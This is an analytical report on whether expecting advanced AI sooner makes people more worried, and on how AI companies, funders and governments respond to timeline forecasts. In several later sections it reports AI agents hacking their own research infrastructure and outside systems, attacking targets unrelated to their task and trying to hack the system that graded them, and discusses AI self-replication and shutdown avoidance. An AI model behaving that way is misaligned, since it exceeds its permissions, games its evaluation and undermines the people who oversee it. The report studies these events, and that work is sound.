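Focus groups are weak evidence for cause and effect. The August participants were not randomly assigned, so they may have been easier to persuade from the start. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect.

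Participants in the July round also supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation". If these results hold in larger samples, advocates could win support for such measures without first convincing people that AI might kill them or that it might do so by 2030.

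### An hour of argument

A longer case for AI risk seems to do more than these short messages, at least for people who choose to hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Kestin, who raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

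People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming companies developed it largely unimpeded, before and after the intervention. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 61% of people didn't change their answer.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
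|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing about the subject.)

Newcomers changed their minds most, although people at every level of familiarity started with similar estimates. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it could easily be due to chance. Arguments plausibly persuade people more when they haven't heard them before, and this result suggests that repeating a warning to an audience that follows AI closely will achieve little.

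The figures probably overstate how much such a talk would change the general public's views. People chose to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title, and their estimates before it were already ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. About 180 people came, but only 89 completed both surveys. If those who left early or ignored the second survey were the least impressed, leaving them out makes the talk look more persuasive. Some may also have given higher answers because they had just heard someone argue for them for an hour, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. The study had no control group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted.

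The event also doesn't separate the effect of timelines from the rest of the argument. Kestin and Soares didn't ask when people expected superhuman AI. A newcomer's estimate could have risen because they now thought it was coming soon, that it would be hard to control, or both.

### Experiments since Menon and Zhang's

Menon and Zhang appear to have run the only published experiment that randomly assigned arrival dates for AI and measured concern. They ran it in March 2024, almost three years ago. People have much more experience of AI now, so they might find a forecast for 2030 more credible than the participants did, or their views might be harder to change.

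Newer experiments on beliefs about AI mostly vary something other than timelines. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos in June 2026. One explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make them more productive, and the third covers an unrelated economic idea. The outcomes include support for AI regulation and for redistribution, but the experiment doesn't vary what people are told about when AI will arrive. With about 500 people per video, it can reliably detect differences of about 0.18 SD, so it could miss effects as large as the one Battiston and colleagues found.

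Fossett (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered an experiment on how beliefs about technological progress affect people's decisions about learning. It was due to run until the end of September 2026. The title suggests that it could involve expectations about the speed of AI progress, but the researchers are keeping the design private so that participants don't learn about it. The experiment may show whether people who expect faster progress choose different courses or careers. That would be useful evidence that changing a belief about AI affects behaviour, although deciding to retrain is very different from supporting AI safety.

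## Whether people who expect AI sooner worry more

Participants in Menon and Zhang's experiment mostly kept their own estimates of when AI would take jobs, so the results provide little evidence about people who already expect AI soon. Surveys can provide such evidence because they record the dates people already believe. The most useful figure would be the correlation between when each person expects AI and how worried they are. None of the large surveys appears to have published it, so the remaining evidence comes from trends over time, comparisons between groups, and one very long debate between forecasters.

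### What the public expects

Americans give early dates for advanced AI when a survey asks for them. Since 2021 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of nationally representative samples of US adults. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report that in mid-2023 the median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. (These medians leave out people who said "never".)

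Of the same 1,099 people, 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, and 71% supported regulation that slows AI development. The Sentience Institute reasons that if people expect such systems within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI laws.

These percentages don't show whether people who expect AGI sooner worry more. The totals would be the same whether the people who expected AGI within two years were the ones who feared extinction or were mostly different people. Researchers could easily check this, because the same people answered both questions and the data are public.

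The dates people gave are also unreliable. The survey didn't define AGI or human-level AI, and the median respondent put AGI three years before human-level AI, although AGI usually means AI that at least matches humans. When another 2023 sample had to say how many years away sentient AI was, only 10% answered "never". But when the same survey included "not sure" as an answer to whether AI could ever be sentient, 24% said no and 38% were not sure. Many of the people who gave a number probably had no real expectation of when sentient AI would arrive.

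Support for regulation is somewhat inflated too. When the Sentience Institute asked people whether they supported regulation that slows AI, 71% said yes, but when it asked whether they opposed such regulation, 37% said yes. These add up to more than 100%, so some people must agree with whichever statement they see.

Researchers in Sweden asked people first whether each AI development would ever happen, and then when. According to *When Will AI Transform Society?*, 72% of those who answered in 2024 thought AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, and 66% thought superintelligent machines beyond human control would never arrive. Fewer than 10% expected such machines within ten years. To convince someone who answers "never" that a development is coming soon, an advocate would first have to convince them that it is possible.

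Among Swedes who gave dates, those who expected one outcome of AI early tended to expect the others early too. The expected date of uncontrollable superintelligence correlated at 0.51 with the expected date of mass unemployment and at 0.53 with the expected date of much better living standards. Some of this may come from people ticking the same box for every question. But it is also consistent with people having a general sense of how fast AI is moving. If they do, persuading someone that AI will arrive sooner would make them expect both the benefits and the harms sooner.

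The survey didn't measure how worried people were, so it can't show whether dates and worry were correlated. Older people gave slightly earlier dates for uncontrollable superintelligence, and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly gave slightly later ones. Both correlations were below 0.2.

There is better evidence for the link between concern and policy support. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed individual answers from the 2023 AIMS supplement. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support slowing it down and to support bans. People who trusted the government also supported regulation more, while people who trusted AI companies or AI itself supported it less. So even if expecting AI sooner does worry people, their support for regulation probably depends partly on whom they trust.

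### Trends since 2021

Since 2021, forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved earlier. Worry about AI has also risen, as we would expect if earlier dates cause worry. The table compares the AIMS survey from November and December 2021 with the one from April and May 2023. Each used a separate sample of about 1,200 people.

| Share of US adults who agreed | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may harm future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |
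| AI may harm people in the US | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| AI may harm me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 57.7% | 61.5% |

The expected date of sentient AI moved closer over the same period, but this was the only question whose wording changed, and Anthis and colleagues advise caution about the result. The average estimate of the chance of sentient AI within 100 years also rose, to 64%. Because the wording of that question stayed the same, this is better evidence that expectations shifted, though the estimate reflects beliefs about whether sentient AI will arrive at least as much as when.

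Support for the ban rose about half as much as fear of personal harm, and the rise narrowly missed statistical significance once Anthis and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Support kept rising and reached 66% in late 2024, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). That is eight points higher than in 2021, an increase too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size.

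Between 2023 and 2024, though, the share of people who thought sentient AI was possible went from 38% to 35%, and the share who thought it already existed went from 19% to 17%. Both changes are small enough to be chance. Support for banning sentient AI therefore seems to have grown without more people believing it can exist.

Several events between the 2021 and 2023 surveys could have changed both people's forecasts and their level of concern. In June 2022 a Google engineer publicly claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient. ChatGPT came out that November. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, a few weeks before the second survey. Someone who used ChatGPT for the first time might have decided both that AI was close and that it was alarming, without either belief causing the other. The two surveys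 therefore can't show whether expecting AI sooner made people worry more.

Most of the support for a ban also existed before many people outside the field were discussing early dates for AI. Support was already 58% in 2021, whereas forecasters consulted in advance had predicted 24%.

Unprompted concern about AI has hardly changed, since almost nobody named technology as the country's most important problem even in Gallup's July 2026 poll. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 72% of respondents agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world, but the pollsters had suggested the issue to them, as in the AP-NORC poll.

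Comparisons between different pollsters are even less reliable. In 2023, 48% of AIMS respondents thought AI was likely to cause extinction, compared with 27% of the registered voters in Jain's 2026 poll. This gap is more likely to come from differences in who was polled and what they were asked than from a real drop in fear of extinction while forecasts were getting shorter.

### Groups that expect faster progress are more optimistic

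The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most recent comparison between experts and the public. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong measured record on short-range forecasting questions). The panel's survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as the human.

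The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The three-year difference is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since they gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

The groups differed more on other questions.

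| | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to have a positive overall effect on the US over 20 years | 70% | 58% | 42% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 70% | 73% | 49% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 51% | 68% | 67% |

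The superforecasters expected the fastest progress and were the most optimistic overall, while the public expected the slowest and was the least optimistic. If expecting AI sooner made people worry more, the pattern would be reversed.

The public also seems to have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete three-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model passed that mark on 8 May, before the survey closed.

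The public's rating of AI's importance is also rising more slowly than the experts' or superforecasters'. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, in spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and only 0.07 for the public.

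A pattern between groups may not hold among the people inside them. Pauketat and colleagues gave the 2024 AIMS survey to a nationally representative sample and to users of Prolific, the website that Hoes and Gilardi used. Of the Prolific users, 84% had some experience with AI, such as talking to a chatbot or reading a book about AI ethics, compared with 52% of the representative sample. The Prolific users also saw AI as less threatening on average. But the analysis of individuals implies that, other things being equal, people with more of these experiences saw AI as more threatening.

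The same could be true of expected AGI dates. Superforecasters might be more optimistic than the public because of their education, income or confidence in institutions, and those who expect AGI earliest might still be the most worried superforecasters. The panel's published group averages can't rule this out.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical in April and May 2023, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

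The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The worried camp were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position.

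Neither side persuaded the other. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. (The definition covered human extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.) The worried camp's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the recent political response to AI.

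The participants mainly looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers, the researchers calculated each participant's implied estimate of the risk if the event didn't happen, and then how far apart the estimates of each sceptic and each worried participant would be, on average, once they knew the answer.

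The best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
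| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts into a 22% chance that testers would find the abilities, and report that the expected gap afterwards would be 21.48 points, about 1.2 points (5%) smaller than before. (A plain weighted average of the figures in the table gives 21.7, a fall of 1.0, so the reported figure may come from the logarithmic scale they used to rank questions.) The gap would shrink only if testers did not find the abilities and Yael became less worried. Finding them would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would.

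The answers to some popular questions made no difference to how much the median person in either camp worried about AI risk. These included whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year until 2030, and whether AI would write published review articles and popular apps by itself. Yet both developments are the kind of news that leads people to expect AGI sooner.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the 5% figure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, so the sceptics' expected changes had to be small. Nobody estimated the combined effect of several surprises. The researchers also picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so disagreements among most experts are probably smaller and might be easier to settle.

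### What the camps disagreed about

Both camps thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century, so doubt about its arrival does not explain their disagreement over risk. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried camp gave 88%. The two camps could still have expected it in different decades, but a sceptic can think powerful AI is very likely to come and still put the risk at around one in a thousand.

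The worried camp and the sceptics disagreed widely about a later milestone, when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The worried camp's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the question is hard to interpret, because a world in which people willingly follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well might count as displacement.

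The camps did differ on when AI would take control of events, but that is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. A sceptic who is persuaded to expect AGI in 2030 may still not expect AI to take control until 2450.

The camps' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severely bad outcome from AI and the worried camp gave 40%. This question also covered milder outcomes than extinction, such as a large fall in human well-being, which must account for some of the agreement. The forecasts therefore don't show that the camps disagreed only about timing.

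The remaining disagreements had little to do with dates. The camps differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, while the worried camp pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

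A low risk estimate didn't always mean a lack of concern. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Using risk estimates to measure support for action would misclassify this person.

### Whether sceptics just haven't read the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, proposes another explanation, which is that many AI experts are unworried because they don't know the safety literature. Field surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning. Two-thirds were academics. 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. (It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.)

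Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity explains only a small part of the differences in opinion. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

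Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about AI safety, rather than the other way round. Two other results count against Field's explanation. Experts who read a short passage arguing for AI risk barely changed their views. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study spent a median of 80 hours on it and summarised the other side's arguments well, but stayed sceptical.

Field's survey included one statement directly about timelines, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% of the experts agreed with it. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 3.2, industry professionals 2.9 and safety researchers 1.9, although the pattern of the averages suggests that only about seven safety researchers answered. Like Andrew Ng, the experts who agreed treat AGI's distance as a reason not to worry, and expecting it sooner ought to weaken that reason.

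The question mixes two beliefs. A person could disagree because they think AGI is close, or because they think a distant danger still deserves attention. Agreement didn't always mean indifference either. Among the same experts, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both statements.

Field also reports that the experts' "timelines" were strongly related to how seriously they took the risk, but these were answers about when humanity *should* build AGI, not when they thought it would. People who consider AGI dangerous naturally want it later, and that preference doesn't show when they expect it.

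Selection bias is a problem for all such surveys. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, and those interested in safety may have been the most likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a single fellowship programme.

Surveys of AI safety leaders have a worse problem, because the leaders chose their careers partly based on the beliefs being measured. Suppose people go into AI safety only if they see at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive by then would have to think it had about an 11% chance of causing one. Someone who gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by then would have to think it had a 50% chance. People in the field who expect AGI later would therefore tend to consider it more dangerous, even if beliefs about timing and danger were unrelated in the wider population. Finding that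 safety leaders expect AGI soon and are very worried doesn't show that one belief caused the other, and neither would a correlation between the two among the leaders.

### If sceptics adopted the worried camp's forecasts

The 2023 project allows a rough calculation of how much timelines matter to people who have thought hard about AI risk. One of its questions was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. Many participants treated such growth as a sign that AI had transformed the economy. The median answers are below.

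| | Sceptics | Worried camp |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such growth by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 0.5% | 26% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't | 0.1% | 19.75% |

The sceptics' overall risk comes to about 0.11% under their own growth forecast (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1). Adopting the worried camp's 43% growth forecast alone would raise it to about 0.27%, closing less than 1% of the gap between the camps. If the worried camp adopted the sceptics' 2% forecast instead, its estimate would fall from about 22.4% to 19.9%, closing about 12% of the gap. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people and fast growth isn't the same thing as AGI. But they suggest that most of the disagreement would remain even if the camps fully agreed about when AI transforms the economy.

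Expecting AI sooner does seem to add to the worry of people who already consider it dangerous. One worried participant, estimating the risk if METR found the dangerous abilities, started from 35% and added 10 percentage points for shorter timelines. Another was unsure, because such a finding would shorten timelines but also make an adequate policy response more likely. Elifland's risk estimates and those on Metaculus were also higher for earlier arrival.

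Experts who expect AI sooner are probably somewhat more worried if they also expect it to be dangerous, but hardly more worried if they don't. The same is likely true of the public, though the relationship is probably weaker because many people's dates are guesses. Across optimists, doubters and worried people together, the correlation between early timelines and worry could easily be close to zero. A pollster could test this by asking the same people whether and when they expect AGI, how dangerous they think it would be, and how worried they are now. With 1,000 respondents, even a correlation of 0.1 would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

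## How companies, funders and governments respond to timelines

A forecast of short AI timelines could affect AI safety a great deal, even if the public ignores it, by changing the plans of a few institutions. For example, a chief executive can postpone a training run, and a foundation can reallocate its budget.

### How a date enters a decision

A forecast tends to matter to an institution when it moves AGI's arrival into the period the institution is planning for. A member of the US House of Representatives who takes office in January 2027 next faces voters in November 2028. If AGI's expected arrival moves from 2060 to 2040, it is still many elections away, but if it moves to 2028, it becomes a problem for the current term. Even then, voters would feel the downsides of a safety law before the election and would never see the catastrophe it prevented.

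Passing a law also takes time. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complained about this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that four years earlier, AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and now they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Legislators who had spent those four years on one law would have designed it for models that no longer mattered.

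AI companies have to order computing power long before they know how much of it they can use. Suppose a data centre costs $70 billion and will earn $100 billion if very capable AI arrives by 2028, but only $40 billion if it arrives later. Building it is profitable on average only if the chance of arrival by 2028 is above 50%. An executive who predicts AGI by 2028 and doesn't build may be less confident than they sound, or may fear bankruptcy if the forecast is off by a year or two. Amodei's Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, covered whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power given its own timelines.

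Competition can make an institution hurry regardless of its own forecast. A company that doesn't expect AGI until 2040 will still rush if it thinks a rival will release a better model next spring. Few governments or funders make their own forecasts, so most have to decide whose to believe.

### Caution or racing

A short timeline can be a reason to slow down, because it leaves little time to make AI safe, or to speed up, because whoever leads now will probably still lead when the most dangerous systems arrive.

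A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) put rough numbers on the case for racing. AI might have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic has an even chance of developing it first, continuing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, while stopping alone gives 60%. Timelines matter here because a company that stops 30 years before AGI can hope for a law that binds its rivals too, or can start again later, but a company that stops two years before AGI probably can't do either.

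This calculation assumes that racing doesn't make AI more dangerous. If competition leaves everyone less time for safety and lowers both figures by 15 points, carrying on gives a 55% chance of a good outcome (the average of 65% and 45%). Stopping is then better, as long as the remaining companies slow down once their rival has gone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this objection to Anthropic, which tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices. He thinks its lead pushes others to race towards superintelligence too, and that the practices they copy are inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

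In OpenAI's plan, *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. They used this short timeline to argue both for building automated researchers, since they think people will need AI's help to make AI safe, and for creating an international body that could slow development when necessary. OpenAI can build the researchers by itself but can't create the international body alone, so in practice the plan speeds up development first.

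### Separating forecasts from events

An institution's stated reason for a decision is only weak evidence of its motive. The motive is even harder to identify after an alarming incident, which can shorten people's timelines and frighten them at the same time. It helps to compare what the institution expected, what had just happened and the reason its leaders gave.

| Decision or statement | Forecast at the time | What had just happened | Reason given |
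|---|---|---|---|
| Careers charity 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI, April 2025 | AGI plausible by 2030 | No single event | Short timeline, serious risks, too little work on them |
| European Commission president's budget speech, May 2025 | AI near human reasoning in 2026, not 2050 | No single event | AI was moving faster than the last budget assumed |
| White House advisers dismiss imminent AGI, August 2025 | AGI not close | Disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 | Predictions of a rapid take-off had failed |
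| OpenAI pauses some training, July 2026 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Its agents hacked other systems | The incident |
| White House safety accord, September 2026 | None | A run of AI safety failures | Companies can police themselves |
| Anthropic delays a training run, November 2026 | Catastrophic AI attacks possible within 6–12 months | The same failures, months earlier | Higher standards of security and alignment |

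### Funders and safety organisations

80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good with their careers, announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It would leave its older material on other subjects online. Its reasons were that AGI might come soon, that the risks were significant, and that few people were working on them.

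80,000 Hours published two versions of the announcement with different dates. On its website, it called it plausible that companies would develop AGI "within the next decade". On a forum for effective altruists, it wrote "by 2030". Ana, the forecaster from the first section, gives a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. She could perhaps accept both statements, so "plausible" gives little idea of how far the organisation's timeline had moved.

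80,000 Hours' decision is still the clearest case of a forecast changing what an institution does. No incident prompted it, and of the three reasons for it, only the expected date had changed much. But 80,000 Hours had ranked AI among the most pressing problems for years, so the short timeline led it to drop other work in favour of something it already worried about. The same forecast would probably have had no effect on a charity that considered AI harmless.

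One reader, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to promise to return to its broader work if short timelines turned out to be wrong, for instance if AI investment fell below a set amount or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. An organisation that changed its focus because of a timeline forecast should be able to say what evidence would make it change back, so asking for such a promise is a good test of whether the decision depends on the forecast.

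Open Philanthropy, a major grant-maker, used a forecast this way much earlier. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, announced that risks from advanced AI would become a priority, and argued that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He thought that chance was enough because the technology was so important and hardly anyone else was funding the work, so his case didn't require a short median timeline. The announcement shows that a forecast can help justify a budget, but it is weaker evidence that a *change* in the forecast did so, since Karnofsky also relied on the problem's neglect.

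### OpenAI's dated goals

When asked in October 2025 when AGI would arrive, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and instead gave a goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The company also aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports both goals alongside a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power.

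Unlike an outside forecaster, a company that sets a target date can improve its chances of meeting that date by committing money and staff. A date also gives investors a reason to pay for computing power, so OpenAI would have had a commercial motive to announce one even if its researchers were unsure.

OpenAI also decides whether it has met its own goals. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its research intern goal on time. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which fits the definition because it includes human direction. The wording of the 2028 goal has been less consistent.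 In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research together with its staff, which is well short of a true automated researcher.

OpenAI slowed down in 2026 because of an incident. On 20 July, after finding that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure in the Hugging Face incident, it shut down part of its training system and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its March 2028 goal. OpenAI had published a short timeline nine months earlier without pausing anything, so the incident explains the pause much better than the timeline does.

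Warnings inside OpenAI seem to have had less effect. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, even people who expected powerful AI soon and had heard specific warnings about it did not act on them before something went wrong.

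### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei expected very powerful AI soon well before he called for a slowdown. In January 2026, in a passage that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its own successor without help. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind:

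- Since about the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.
- In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

The second reason is itself partly a forecast. He learned from the incident what misaligned agents would do, and he estimated from his timeline how soon such agents might be strong enough to cause a catastrophe. The incident made the forecast harder to dismiss, and the forecast was a reason to take seriously an incident that hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

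Amodei also explained why he hadn't wanted a pause in 2023, when thousands of people called for one. He thought the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI, so companies would have had no good use for the extra time. His case for slowing down therefore depends on what models can already do as well as how soon stronger ones will arrive.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected stopping AI development, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and that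 no incident or suspected incident had caused the delay.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment and similar projects. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it to help develop better ones.

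Anthropic may have had other motives. Its shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, and a reputation for care may help to sell them. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from an industry-wide limit on speed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for something else anyway.

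A delay that gives up part of a company's lead is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a three-month lead. But six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, and in September he had written that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The delay probably reflects both his shorter timeline and the summer's incident, even though nothing new had gone wrong in November. The January forecast alone had not led to a delay, and a commercial motive may have made the decision easier.

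### Duties tied to abilities instead of dates

Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks in which their commitments depend on what a model can do. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Each company lists dangerous abilities, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards if it finds them.

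People who disagree about timelines can agree on a rule or law that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated level of ability. A rule that took effect in a particular year would burden companies needlessly if AI reached that level later than expected, and would start too late to help if AI reached it sooner.

OpenAI applied its framework on 7 August 2026, after finding preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have "critical" cyber abilities. It required staff to run Astra in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work it tracked fell by another 59.2%. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, whose use of computing power rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the fall. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the tracked computing power, and total use fell by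 only about 2%. A requirement that applies to only one model can make work on that model safer while hardly slowing the company down. The same could happen during Anthropic's delay, if it uses the spare computing power to improve its models in other ways.

Under these frameworks, a company still needs timelines to decide when to start preparing. Suppose it needs nine months to secure its computers against foreign spies. If it waits until a test reveals a dangerous ability in a model, it will have to stop using that model for nine months or leave it poorly protected. To avoid this, it has to start at least nine months before the dangerous model arrives, so it has to forecast when that will be.

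The frameworks have weaknesses that forecasts cannot fix. Companies run many of the tests themselves and decide how to interpret ambiguous results. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, but a company facing closer competition could wait for proof. A model could also gain a dangerous ability between tests, which is more likely the faster AI improves.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of officials give some idea of how governments respond to sudden progress. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

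| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Think the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall effect until 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
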